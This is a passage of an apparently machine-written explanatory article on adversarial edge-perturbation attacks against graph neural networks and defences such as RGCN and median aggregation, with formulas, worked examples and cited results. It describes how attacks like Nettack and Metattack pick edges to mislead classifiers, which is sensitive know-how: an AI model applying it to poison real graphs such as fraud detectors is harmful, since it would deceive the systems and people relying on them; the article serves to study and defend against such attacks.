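# Defending graph neural networks against changed edges: robust aggregation and learned graph structure

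## How can a few changed edges mislead a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. For each node, it computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Combining the neighbours' numbers into one result is called aggregation. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys uses that include recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

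Researchers mostly study attacks on these networks using the task of node classification. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and every paper belongs to one subject class. Only a few papers are labeled, and the network has to infer the other labels from the words in each paper and the citations between papers.

The citations are vulnerable because on many platforms an outsider can create edges at will. In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example of a credit card fraudster who makes a few transactions with high-credit users and so looks like one of them to a GNN-based detector.

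### From the graph to a prediction

The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In Cora, the most common citation benchmark, each node is a paper, and its row in $X$ has 1,433 entries that record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper.

The usual undefended baseline is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. With two layers it is

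$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The innermost product, $XW^{(0)}$, turns each paper's word list into a short list of scores, using weights learned during training. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's scores with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' scores. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second weight matrix, $W^{(1)}$, converts the results into one score per class, and a second multiplication by $\hat A$ combines these scores across neighbours. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{ic}$ is the probability that node $i$ belongs to class $c$.

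The normalisation inside $\hat A$ has three ingredients. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features stay in the sum. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of neighbours plus one, $\tilde D_{ii}=d_i+1$. Multiplying by $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ on both sides then gives neighbour $j$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}$$

in the sum for node $i$. This keeps the sums for well-connected nodes from swelling with every extra edge. Kipf and Welling preferred it to a version that added the self-connection after normalising, which could make gradients explode or vanish in a deep network.

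Deleting $\hat A$ from the formula leaves an ordinary two-layer network that classifies each paper in isolation. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 55.9% accuracy without the graph and 79.8% for the GCN. All of that gain comes through $\hat A$, which an attacker can change by editing $A$. Because the formula applies $\hat A$ twice, anything within two steps of a node can influence its prediction, so the attacker does not need to touch the victim's own edges.

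### One inserted edge

Strip the network down to one layer and one number per node, and suppose that a positive result means "neural networks" and a negative one "theory". A paper has the score $+0.2$ and two neighbours with scores $+0.4$ and $+0.6$. The plain average of the three is $+0.4$, which is the right class. Now an attacker adds one edge to a theory paper with the score $-2$:

$$\frac{0.2+0.4+0.6-2}{4}=-0.2.$$

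The paper changes class although nobody altered a word of it.

In general, let $k$ be the number of values in the average (the node and its neighbours) and $m$ their mean. One inserted neighbour with value $x$ moves the mean to

$$m'=m+\frac{x-m}{k+1}.$$

This expression puts no limit on the influence of $x$, but a larger $k$ protects a node by diluting that influence. If the same paper had 20 neighbours instead of two, with the mean still at $+0.4$, the hostile edge would lower the average only to about $+0.29$. The attacker would need five such edges to change the sign, and the number needed grows in proportion to $k$.

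Deletion is much weaker in this example. Cutting the edge to the $+0.6$ neighbour leaves $+0.3$, and cutting both edges leaves the paper's own $+0.2$. The true neighbours mostly belong to the same class as the paper, so removing them takes away evidence for that class without adding evidence for another.

In the GCN's weighted sum for node $i$, every term shares the factor $1/\sqrt{d_i+1}$, so the sign depends on $\sum_j h_j/\sqrt{d_j+1}$, where $h_j$ is the score of node $j$ and the sum runs over the node and its neighbours. A neighbour with few edges therefore counts for more than a hub with the same score, so a false edge to a paper with few citation links shifts this sum more than one to a paper with many.

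Real networks are about this fragile. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tuned a GCN on Cora, picked 50 nodes that it classified correctly, and allowed one edge change per node. Six published attacks each flipped 26% to 32% of the predictions. A simple rule that chose edges by degree and features, without using a model, flipped 13%. These rates don't describe the whole graph, because the 50 targets included the ten nodes on which the GCN was least sure, the ten on which it was most sure, and the ten with the most neighbours.

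The same benchmark confirms that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier studies included too few of these nodes among their targets, which made the attacks look stronger than they were.

### What the attacker can do and know

Attack results mean little without the rules under which the attacker worked, and papers differ on several of them at once.

One difference between attacks is when the attacker changes the edges. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes them after the defender has trained on the clean graph and the weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes them before training, so the defender fits the weights to a corrupted graph. Poisoning suits the citation benchmarks fairly well because their unlabelled test papers are in the same graph as the training papers from the start.

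A local attack aims at one chosen node, while a global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set. Many papers call these "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks. A local attack may be direct, changing the target's own edges, or it may work only through edges at other nodes. In both local and global attacks, the attacker has a budget $\Delta$, the number of edges they may add or delete. The budget is a handful of edges or a number tied to the target's degree for local attacks, and usually a percentage of all edges for global attacks.

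Knowledge is the remaining variable. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, use three grades:

- A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the training data and the labels.
- A gray-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the parameters. The usual recourse is to train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, attack that, and hope that the same edges also fool the real target. This is a transfer attack.
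- A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor training labels, and can only see the graph and features and query the model for outputs.

An attacker may also know which defence is in place and be able to fit the attack to it, and this turned out to determine whether the defences worked.

Poisoning is the harder problem for the attacker, because any change to the graph also changes the weights. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write it as an optimisation problem on two levels:

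$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde A,X),y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ stands for the labels, and $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within $\Delta$ edge changes of the clean graph $A$. In the inner problem, on the right, the defender unknowingly trains on the altered graph $\tilde A$ and obtains the weights $\theta^*$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the altered graph on which the trained network performs worst. For evasion, the defender trains on the clean $A$ instead, so $\theta^*$ is a constant and the attacker no longer has to solve a nested problem.

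A second difficulty in both cases is that an edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it slightly, as one can change the brightness of a pixel. Exhaustive search is also infeasible. A graph of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker with a 5% budget may have to choose about 400 of them together.

### Three standard attacks

Most of the defence literature measures itself against three algorithms, each of which gets round these difficulties in its own way.

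*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a local attack. Nettack uses a surrogate GCN without the ReLU, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, so it can quickly compute exactly how any single flip (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one) would change the target's scores. It repeatedly makes the most harmful flip until the budget runs out, skipping flips that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution.

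*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presents Metattack, a global poisoning attack that treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. Metattack trains a surrogate model and differentiates the attacker's loss through all the training steps to estimate how adding or removing the edge between each pair of nodes would affect the trained model. It then makes the change with the best estimated effect for the attacker and repeats the process.

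Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) brought projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack assigns every possible edge flip a value between 0 and 1, which allows ordinary gradient steps. After each step, a projection adjusts the values so that their sum stays within the budget. The attacker then uses the final values as probabilities to draw several random graphs, and keeps the most damaging one that respects the budget.

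All three work well against a plain GCN. In a test where Nettack could alter features as well as edges, with a budget of the target's degree plus two, it cut the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. When it could only act through five nodes in the target's neighbourhood, the share fell only to 67%. Zügner and colleagues found that the GCN still classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours correctly, against 5% of those with more than a hundred. The gap is small because the budget grew with the degree, which cancels most of the protection that a large $k$ gives.

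In a global attack on Cora, Xu and colleagues changed 5% of the edges and raised the error rate of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%. Metattack, which also changed 5% of the edges, raised the error rate of a retrained GCN from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, a different extract of the Cora data that some papers label "Cora".

Zügner and Günnemann then poisoned a quarter of the edges and tested the weights trained on each graph, clean and poisoned, on the other. The clean graph's weights still gave 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, down from 85%, but the poisoned graph's weights did badly even on the clean one. At least for this attack, the harm lies in what the network learns during training, so a defence that only cleans the graph at prediction time would come too late.

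### What the attacks have in common

Attackers who use these algorithms mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes. Of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML, 71.4% were insertions between nodes of different classes, 9.4% were insertions within a class, 15.3% were deletions within a class, and 3.9% were deletions between classes. Jin, Li and colleagues counted 226 insertions and 27 deletions on Cora at a 5% budget, and 181 insertions and 2 deletions on Citeseer, another citation graph. They also found that most of the new edges joined papers with very little vocabulary in common.

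This is what we would expect from the small example, and it depends on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field, so averaging over a paper's neighbours mostly combines papers from that field, and a false edge to another field is an efficient way to mislead the network. Ngo and colleagues include two graphs with the opposite tendency, heterophily (Squirrel and Chameleon), but research on defences has developed almost entirely on homophilous graphs.

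Most defences start from the observation that attackers join dissimilar nodes, but crossing class lines does not by itself make an edge harmful. Xu and colleagues tested a baseline called DICE, which uses all the true labels to delete random edges within classes and insert random edges between them. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised the error on Cora from 18.2% to 18.9%, while PGD raised it to 28.0%. Zügner and Günnemann drew the same conclusion from their own comparison, but left open what makes the edges an attack chooses so destructive.

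The observation also describes only how certain attack algorithms behaved when no defence was in place, and an attacker could behave differently.

### The test graphs

Most experiments in this literature use some of the same four graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs, and Polblogs is a network of American political blogs from around the 2004 election. In Polblogs, the edges are links between blogs and the classes are political leanings. Kipf and Welling used the whole citation graphs, but most work on attacks keeps only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes in which a path connects every pair.

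| Graph | Nodes, edges (whole) | Nodes, edges (largest component) | Classes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708, 5,429 | 2,485, 5,069 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | 3,327, 4,732 | 2,110, 3,668 | 6 | 3,703 |
| Pubmed | 19,717, 44,338 | 19,717, 44,338 | 3 | 500 |
| Polblogs | – | 1,222, 16,714 | 2 | none |

These graphs are small and sparse. A node in the largest component of Cora has about four neighbours on average, and one edge matters most when a node has few neighbours. Polblogs is much denser, but its nodes have no features, so a classifier has nothing else to rely on when the edges are misleading.

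On the citation graphs, papers can be classified from their words alone, which gives a useful baseline. Jin, Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora after Metattack and saw accuracy fall from 83.5% on the clean graph to 76.6% with 5% of edges changed and 47.5% with 25%. A version that ignored the graph and used only the words scored 62.1%, and the GCN fell below this somewhere between 15% and 20% of changed edges. On Pubmed the words alone gave 84.1%, and the GCN was already below that at 5%. A defence that cannot beat the words-only classifier is not worth using, even if it is far more accurate than the GCN.

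The absolute numbers are less reliable than the pattern. For the same attack at 25% on the same graph, Jin, Li and colleagues report 38.4% for the GCN, nine points below the figure above.

### Two ways to respond

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the architecture or the training. Defences that improve the training include adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model while fitting it. Xu and colleagues used it to reduce the error on Cora under their own attack from 28.0% to 22.0%. The other two groups correspond to two different explanations of what goes wrong in the small example.

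One view is that the average is at fault. False edges can stay in the graph if the network uses robust aggregation, which combines neighbours so that a few bad ones cannot move the result far. The median of the four numbers $-2$, $0.2$, $0.4$ and $0.6$ is $+0.3$, which keeps the paper in its class despite the false edge. RGCN, one of the earliest defences of this kind, keeps a weighted average but gives less weight to neighbours whose representations look uncertain.

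The other view is that the graph is at fault. Graph structure learning treats the edge weights as unknowns and fits a replacement for $A$, guided by properties that real graphs tend to have, such as similar features at both ends of an edge. In the example, cutting the weight of the false edge from 1 to anything below 0.6 would make the average positive again. Pro-GNN, the best-known method of this kind, fits the new graph and the classifier together.

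Robust aggregation and structure learning overlap, because giving a neighbor a small weight in the average can be mathematically equivalent to weakening its edge in the graph. But robust aggregation recomputes the weights in each layer from the representations it combines at a node, whereas structure learning can use information from the structure of the whole graph.

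## How does RGCN use Gaussian distributions to discount suspect neighbours?

The Robust Graph Convolutional Network (RGCN) is a GCN that gives every node two lists of numbers instead of one. The first is the usual representation. The second gives a variance for each entry of the first, which should be large where that entry is unreliable. Neighbours with large variances count for less in the average. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented RGCN in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to make a GCN robust to attack.

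Zhu and colleagues started from attackers' tendency to join dissimilar nodes, which makes an attacked neighbourhood look abnormal. A plain vector has no room for that information, so they represented nodes as Gaussian distributions, which have a variance as well as a mean. They expected the variances to absorb the effects of an attack. *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, states the underlying assumption that adversarial nodes may have high prediction uncertainty.

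*Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2017) had already represented nodes as Gaussians, and found that on Cora, nodes had higher variances when there were more classes among the nodes within three steps. But it trained the variances with a loss that requires a node's distribution to be closer to those of its neighbours than to those of nodes two steps away, and so on outwards. RGCN has no such loss, so we can't assume that its variances behave the same way.

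### Means and variances

RGCN represents node $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_i^{(l)},\ \mathrm{diag}(v_i^{(l)})\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is a list of means and $v_i$ a list of variances. The first layer computes both from the node's own features $x_i$, using two separate sets of trained weights:

$$\mu_i^{(1)}=\mathrm{ELU}\big(x_iW_\mu^{(0)}\big),\qquad v_i^{(1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_iW_v^{(0)}\big).$$

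RGCN applies ELU, a relative of ReLU that allows negative values, to the means, which can be negative, and ReLU to the variances, which cannot. This step does not yet use information from a node's neighbours.

In later layers the network has to average distributions instead of numbers. If the values $h_j$ are independent and Gaussian, then for fixed weights $w_j$

$$\sum_j w_jh_j\ \sim\ \mathcal N\Big(\sum_j w_j\mu_j,\ \sum_j w_j^2v_j\Big).$$

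The second sum squares the weights because variance is in squared units. The plain average of three independent values, each with variance 0.3, has variance $3\times\frac19\times0.3=0.1$, since independent errors partly cancel.

Zhu and colleagues assume independence to keep the computation tractable, but this assumption is doubtful on a graph. After one round of averaging, two papers that cite the same third paper have both taken in its representation, so their errors are related. If those errors tend to go in the same direction, the formula gives a variance that is too low.

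### The discount

RGCN gives each neighbour the weight

$$\alpha_j=\exp(-\gamma v_j),$$

where the defender chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$, a neighbour with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its influence, one with variance 1 keeps 37%, and one with variance 3 keeps 5%. With $\gamma=0$ there is no discount. The network computes $\alpha_j$ separately for each entry, so it can discount a neighbour in one dimension and keep it in another.

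Combining this weight with the GCN's degree weights gives the full layer:

$$\mu_i^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_j\frac{\mu_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\,W_\mu^{(l)}\Big),$$

$$v_i^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j\frac{v_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}\odot\alpha_j^{(l)}}{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}\,W_v^{(l)}\Big).$$

The sums run over node $i$ and its neighbours, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second line squares both the degree weight and $\alpha_j$, following the rule for sums.

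The sums follow ordinary probability theory if the Gaussians are independent, but the way RGCN applies its weight matrices does not. A Gaussian passed through a ReLU is no longer Gaussian, so Zhu and colleagues apply separate matrices and activation functions to the means and the variances. If a single matrix $W$ acted on the random vector, the squares of its entries would determine the new variances, but RGCN learns $W_v$ without that constraint. The "variance" is therefore closer to a second set of learned features that the network uses to discount neighbours, and it is not guaranteed to measure uncertainty.

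### Sampling and the loss

After the last layer $L$, RGCN draws a random sample from each node's distribution as the input to softmax:

$$z_i=\mu_i^{(L)}+\epsilon\odot\sqrt{v_i^{(L)}},\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Writing the sample this way, known as the reparameterisation trick, confines the randomness to $\epsilon$, so the loss remains differentiable with respect to the means and variances. A large output variance makes a labelled node's scores noisy, which raises the expected classification loss. That loss alone would therefore favour small output variances.

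A second term in the loss works on the first layer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to compare each node's first-layer distribution with a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_i^{(1)},\mathrm{diag}(v_i^{(1)}))\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)=\frac12\sum_{i,k}\big(v_{ik}+\mu_{ik}^2-1-\ln v_{ik}\big),$$

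where $k$ runs over the entries of the list. Each term is smallest when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Because $-\ln v$ grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero, the penalty stops the variances from vanishing. Zhu and colleagues give its purpose as ensuring that the representations really are Gaussian.

The full loss adds the usual penalty on large weights in the first layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{class}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}}+\beta_2\big(\|W_\mu^{(0)}\|^2+\|W_v^{(0)}\|^2\big).$$

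Zhu and colleagues set both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to $5\times10^{-4}$. On clean Cora, moderate values of either raised accuracy and large ones lowered it. RGCN's running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges, as a GCN's does.

None of these terms refers to an attack, a suspicious edge or a conflict between neighbours. The KL penalty pulls every node towards the same variance, attacked or not. Attacked nodes can end up with higher variances than others only indirectly, as a result of training the network to classify the labelled nodes.

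### The released code is a different network

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the original RGCN code and the DeepRobust library's version match each other but differ slightly from the paper. In the code, the first layer also averages over neighbours. Each layer multiplies by the weight matrices, applies the activation functions, computes $\alpha$, and then averages. The KL penalty applies to the first-layer values before averaging.

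The difference between the paper's equations and its code matters because Zhu and colleagues used two layers in all their experiments. In the equations, a two-layer RGCN averages only once, so a prediction depends on the node and its direct neighbours, and the discount depends only on each neighbour's own words and the trained weights. The code averages twice, like a two-layer GCN. Its second discount uses variances that the first layer has averaged over neighbours, so a changed edge can alter this discount.

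GreatX's *Source code for graphwar.nn.layers.robust_conv*, an independent version of the layer, follows the same order as the released code. The complete model in GreatX draws new noise for every prediction, in both training and testing, so the same node can get different scores on two runs. Its KL penalty also has the wrong sign on the variance term, so the penalty keeps falling as the variance grows. Experiments that use different libraries may therefore test somewhat different defences under the same name.

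### A worked example

In a simple one-dimensional example, $\gamma=1$ and the degree weights amount to dividing by 3. A node has two genuine neighbours, each with mean 1, and a third with mean $-4$ that the attacker has added. The plain average is $-0.67$, which gives the wrong class.

Now give the honest neighbours variance 0.1 and the false one variance 1.0. The weights are 0.905, 0.905 and 0.368, and

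$$\frac{0.905\times1+0.905\times1+0.368\times(-4)}{3}\approx0.11.$$

The discount has restored the right class, though only just. If the false neighbour also has variance 0.1, all the weights are equal and

$$\frac{0.905\times(1+1-4)}{3}\approx-0.60.$$

Here the defence only shrinks the answer by a tenth. RGCN doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one, and doing so would only bring back the $-0.67$.

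The discount therefore depends on whether the false neighbour happens to have a high variance. In this example, the variance needs to be above $\ln(4/1.81)\approx0.79$. If the false neighbour's mean were $-10$, the threshold would be about 1.71. For any fixed variance, a neighbour's contribution is proportional to its mean, as in a plain average, so RGCN sets no upper limit on how much one low-variance neighbour can contribute.

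### The weight belongs to the sender

The discount $\alpha_j=\exp(-\gamma v_j)$ depends on the neighbour $j$ that sends its representation but not on the node $i$ that receives it, so a neighbour has the same discount in every sum it enters.

A theory paper with typical theory vocabulary is good evidence about the other theory papers it is linked to, so training will probably give it a low variance. If an attacker links it to a paper on neural networks, it becomes misleading for that one paper but keeps its low variance and nearly full weight. Raising its variance would protect the victim, but would also reduce the useful information its real neighbours get from it. The discount is better suited to a node that is a poor guide for all its neighbours, such as a paper whose words don't clearly fit any class. An attacker doesn't need such nodes, and would likely do better with the clearest members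 of the wrong class, because they have large means and, presumably, small variances.

There is a further complication when the attack is on the node's own edges. Suppose that the attacked node's variance does rise, as Zhu and colleagues intended. Its influence on other nodes then falls, which limits the spread of the damage, and they do present the discount as a way to stop attacks from propagating. But the weights of the false neighbours in the victim's own sum stay the same. The weight that falls is the one on the victim's edge to itself. To see the effect, let one of the two honest values in the example be the victim's own, and let its variance rise to 1.0 while the others stay at 0.1:

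$$\frac{0.368\times1+0.905\times1+0.905\times(-4)}{3}\approx-0.78.$$

This is worse than the plain average.

*Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes UAG, a defence that computes a weight for each node and gives each edge the smaller of its two nodes' weights. This doesn't remove the problem. If the victim is less certain than all of its neighbours, every one of its edges gets the victim's own weight, so the whole sum shrinks by the same factor without changing sign. If a false neighbour is less certain than the victim, RGCN would have discounted it anyway.

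### Disagreement does not raise the variance

Suppose a node has two neighbours with means $+1$ and $-1$, each with variance 0.1. Leaving out the discount for simplicity, their average has mean 0 and variance $(0.1+0.1)/4=0.05$, which is lower than either neighbour's variance. The variance would also be 0.05 if both means were $+1$, so it doesn't reflect the difference between the neighbours' means.

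This follows from the rule for sums of Gaussians. If each neighbour's value fluctuates independently around its own mean, the rule gives the fluctuation of the average, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how far apart the means are. In RGCN's update for $v_i$, no mean appears at all. The attacked node in the worked example shows the same thing. With the discount in place, its variance comes to

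$$\frac{0.1\times0.905^2+0.1\times0.905^2+1.0\times0.368^2}{9}\approx0.033,$$

although one of its three neighbours has mean $-4$ and the others have mean 1. Before any trained matrix changes that figure, it corresponds to a weight of 97%.

A different model would treat the two neighbours at $+1$ and $-1$ as alternative estimates of a single quantity. By the law of total variance, an estimate picked at random would have a variance equal to the average variance of the estimates plus the variance between their means, which is $0.1+1=1.1$. At $\gamma=1$ the weight would be 0.33, against 0.95 for a variance of 0.05. Feng and colleagues instead use this law to split a prediction's uncertainty into a part that comes from the model's weights and a part that comes from the data.

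RGCN's trained matrices could partly compensate. Papers from different classes may have different patterns of variances, and a later layer could learn to respond to a mixture of two such patterns. But it would have to infer the classes from the variances alone, and a two-layer network offers very few opportunities to do so.

Feng and colleagues criticised RGCN for leaving out the uncertainty that comes from the graph's structure. They therefore trained UAG's variances on a direct measure of disagreement, the number of different labels among a node's labelled neighbours within two steps. They found that accuracy fell as this number rose on both clean and attacked graphs, and they reported that UAG outperformed RGCN by a significant margin. However, they counted the labels on the clean graph, which a defender doesn't have if the graph was poisoned before training.

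Some later work takes a different approach. *Robust and Generalizable GNN Fine-Tuning via Uncertainty-aware Adapter Learning* (2025) uses Gaussian representations to adapt pretrained networks to new tasks, and each layer computes a node's mean and variance from that node's own input.

### The original experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested RGCN on the full Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed graphs, with 20 labelled papers per class for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They compared it with a GCN and with the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour but which nobody designed as a defence. To keep the comparison fair, they gave RGCN 16 means and 16 variances per node in the hidden layer, against 32 ordinary numbers for the GCN. On clean graphs, averaged over ten runs, the defence cost little or nothing:

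| Accuracy on the clean graph | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| GAT | 83.0% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| RGCN | 82.8% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

They then ran three kinds of attack:

- **Random edges.** They added false edges between randomly chosen nodes before training, from a tenth as many as the real edges up to an equal number, and measured accuracy on the whole test set.
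- **RL-S2V.** This local evasion attack uses reinforcement learning to choose edges at the target. They allowed up to ten changes per target.
- **Nettack.** They retrained each model on the altered graph, with up to five changes to the target's own edges, or up to ten changes elsewhere.

RGCN was more accurate than both baselines on all three graphs under every attack. Adding random edges quickly reduced the accuracy of GAT, one of the baselines, so learning the weights does not by itself make them robust. Direct Nettack remained very effective against all three models. Zhu and colleagues stopped at five changes because beyond that all three models were too inaccurate to be useful in practice.

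Zhu and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ on Cora under random edges. Every positive value they tested (0.5, 1 and 1.5) gave better accuracy than 0, and the gap widened as they added more edges. Values that were too large reduced accuracy, probably because they also blocked messages along real edges. Since the version with $\gamma=0$ still has variances and sampling, this is fair evidence that the discount itself helps against random edges. The network may learn which papers are poor predictors of their neighbours' classes, and such papers do more harm when many edges are meaningless. They did not report the same comparison under Nettack, where the attacker picks the neighbours.

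The attack results may be weak evidence of RGCN's robustness. The researchers limited local attacks to nodes with more than ten neighbours, on the grounds that attackers want to go unnoticed and that well-connected nodes are usually more valuable. But plain averaging protects these nodes best, and they are far from typical in a graph as sparse as Cora. The researchers knew of no publicly available method for global attacks, so they used random edges as an illustration, which is a very mild attack. When Jin, Li and colleagues later changed 25% of Cora's edges with Metattack, RGCN did no better than a GCN.

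A larger gap is that none of the attacks in the evaluation was adapted to RGCN. Nettack chooses which edges to change by attacking a simplified GCN, and Zügner and colleagues describe training the final model on the changed graph as a test of whether the attack transfers. Zhu and colleagues ran RL-S2V with its default settings. They considered it a strength that RGCN uses no information about the attack or its targets, and concluded that it applies to any attack strategy. But when Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted an attack to RGCN, ordinary gradients through the model were enough to make the attack strong.

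### The rise in variance

The main direct evidence for the mechanism is a plot of the average first-layer variance of the attacked nodes as Nettack changes more of their edges, from no changes up to ten. The average rises clearly on all three graphs, and Zhu and colleagues took this as confirmation that the variances absorb the attack. Jin, Li and colleagues went further in their review and wrote that attacked nodes had been verified to have higher variances than normal ones, but the plot includes only attacked nodes, so it doesn't compare the two groups.

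The rise also has little effect on the discount. All of the plotted averages lie between 0.14 and 0.26, which correspond to weights of 0.87 and 0.77 at $\gamma=1$, so even a rise across the whole range would reduce a node's influence by only about a ninth. Changes at some nodes or in some dimensions may be much larger than the change in the average.

The rise in the variances is odd. The paper's equations give $v_i^{(1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_iW_v^{(0)})$, where $x_i$ encodes the words in the document at node $i$. The attacks in these experiments changed only edges, so $x_i$ stays the same, and the variance can change only because the network was retrained on the altered graph and learned a different $W_v^{(0)}$. All nodes share that matrix, and a few changed edges at one node seem unlikely to alter it in a way that affects that node in particular.

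A more likely explanation is in the released code, where the first layer averages the variances over neighbours with weights $1/((d_i+1)(d_j+1))$, so a neighbour with few edges counts for more. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, analysed Nettack's objective and concluded that the attack tends to give the target new neighbours with few edges. This tendency and the weighting could together raise the target's variance even if none of the new neighbours looks suspicious.

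To see how, give every node the same discounted variance $s$. Take a target with 11 neighbours that have four edges each. Before any trained matrix acts on it, its averaged variance is

$$\frac{s}{12}\Big(\frac{11}{5}+\frac1{12}\Big)\approx0.190\,s.$$

Then add five neighbours that have two edges each, counting the new one:

$$\frac{s}{17}\Big(\frac{11}{5}+\frac1{17}+\frac53\Big)\approx0.231\,s.$$

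The variance rises by 21%, and it would rise by the same amount if the five new neighbours belonged to the target's own class. If they had ten edges each, it would fall by 16%, again regardless of class. Zhu and colleagues did not report a test that could separate the two explanations, such as adding harmless edges to neighbours with equally few edges and checking whether the variance rose as much.

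## How do medians and similar estimators limit the influence of bad neighbours?

In RGCN, one low-variance neighbour can move a node's representation by any amount. Since the 1960s, statisticians working on robust statistics have studied averages that limit how far any one value can move the result, and several GNN defences use them.

Suppose a node has four neighbours with values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and $-8$, and an attacker supplied the $-8$. The mean is $-1.25$, which has the wrong sign. The median is halfway between the two middle values, at 0.95. If the attacker finds a neighbour with the value $-8{,}000$ instead, the mean drops to about $-1{,}999$, but the median is still 0.95.

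### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its result arbitrarily far. For an estimator $t$ and a set $X$ of $n$ values,

$$\epsilon^*(t,X)=\min_{1\le m\le n}\Big\{\frac mn:\ \sup_{\tilde X_m}\big\|t(X)-t(\tilde X_m)\big\|=\infty\Big\},$$

where $\tilde X_m$ stands for any set obtained by replacing $m$ of the values. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because one bad value is enough. The median has $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, or about one half. That is the best possible value: once the false values outnumber the genuine ones, nothing in the data tells the two groups apart.

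An attacker who inserts edges adds values instead of replacing them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore measure the inserted share of all values, $m/(n+m)$, where $m$ values are inserted and $n$ are genuine. The GCN's weighted mean breaks down, meaning it can be pushed to infinity, at a share of $1/(n+1)$, or one inserted value. The median breaks down at one half, when there are as many inserted values as genuine ones. Deletions leave only genuine values, so they cannot push the result to infinity. Chen and colleagues see this as why insertions do more damage.

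They tested the idea by training a GCN and trying every possible single edge change at every node. One insertion was enough to change the prediction for 79.6% of nodes in Cora and 84.7% in Citeseer, while one deletion was enough for only about 14% in each. The insertion rates are far above the 26% to 32% that Ngo and colleagues measured for published one-edge attacks on Cora. The two studies chose targets and trained networks differently, and exhaustive search also finds edges that a faster attack can miss.

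### Median and trimmed-mean GCNs

Chen and colleagues changed only the aggregation step of the GCN. In each dimension, they sort the values of a node and its neighbours into $h_{(1)}\le\dots\le h_{(n)}$ and take either the median or the trimmed mean

$$a=\frac{1}{n-2\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\sum_{u=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor+1}^{n-\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}h_{(u)}.$$

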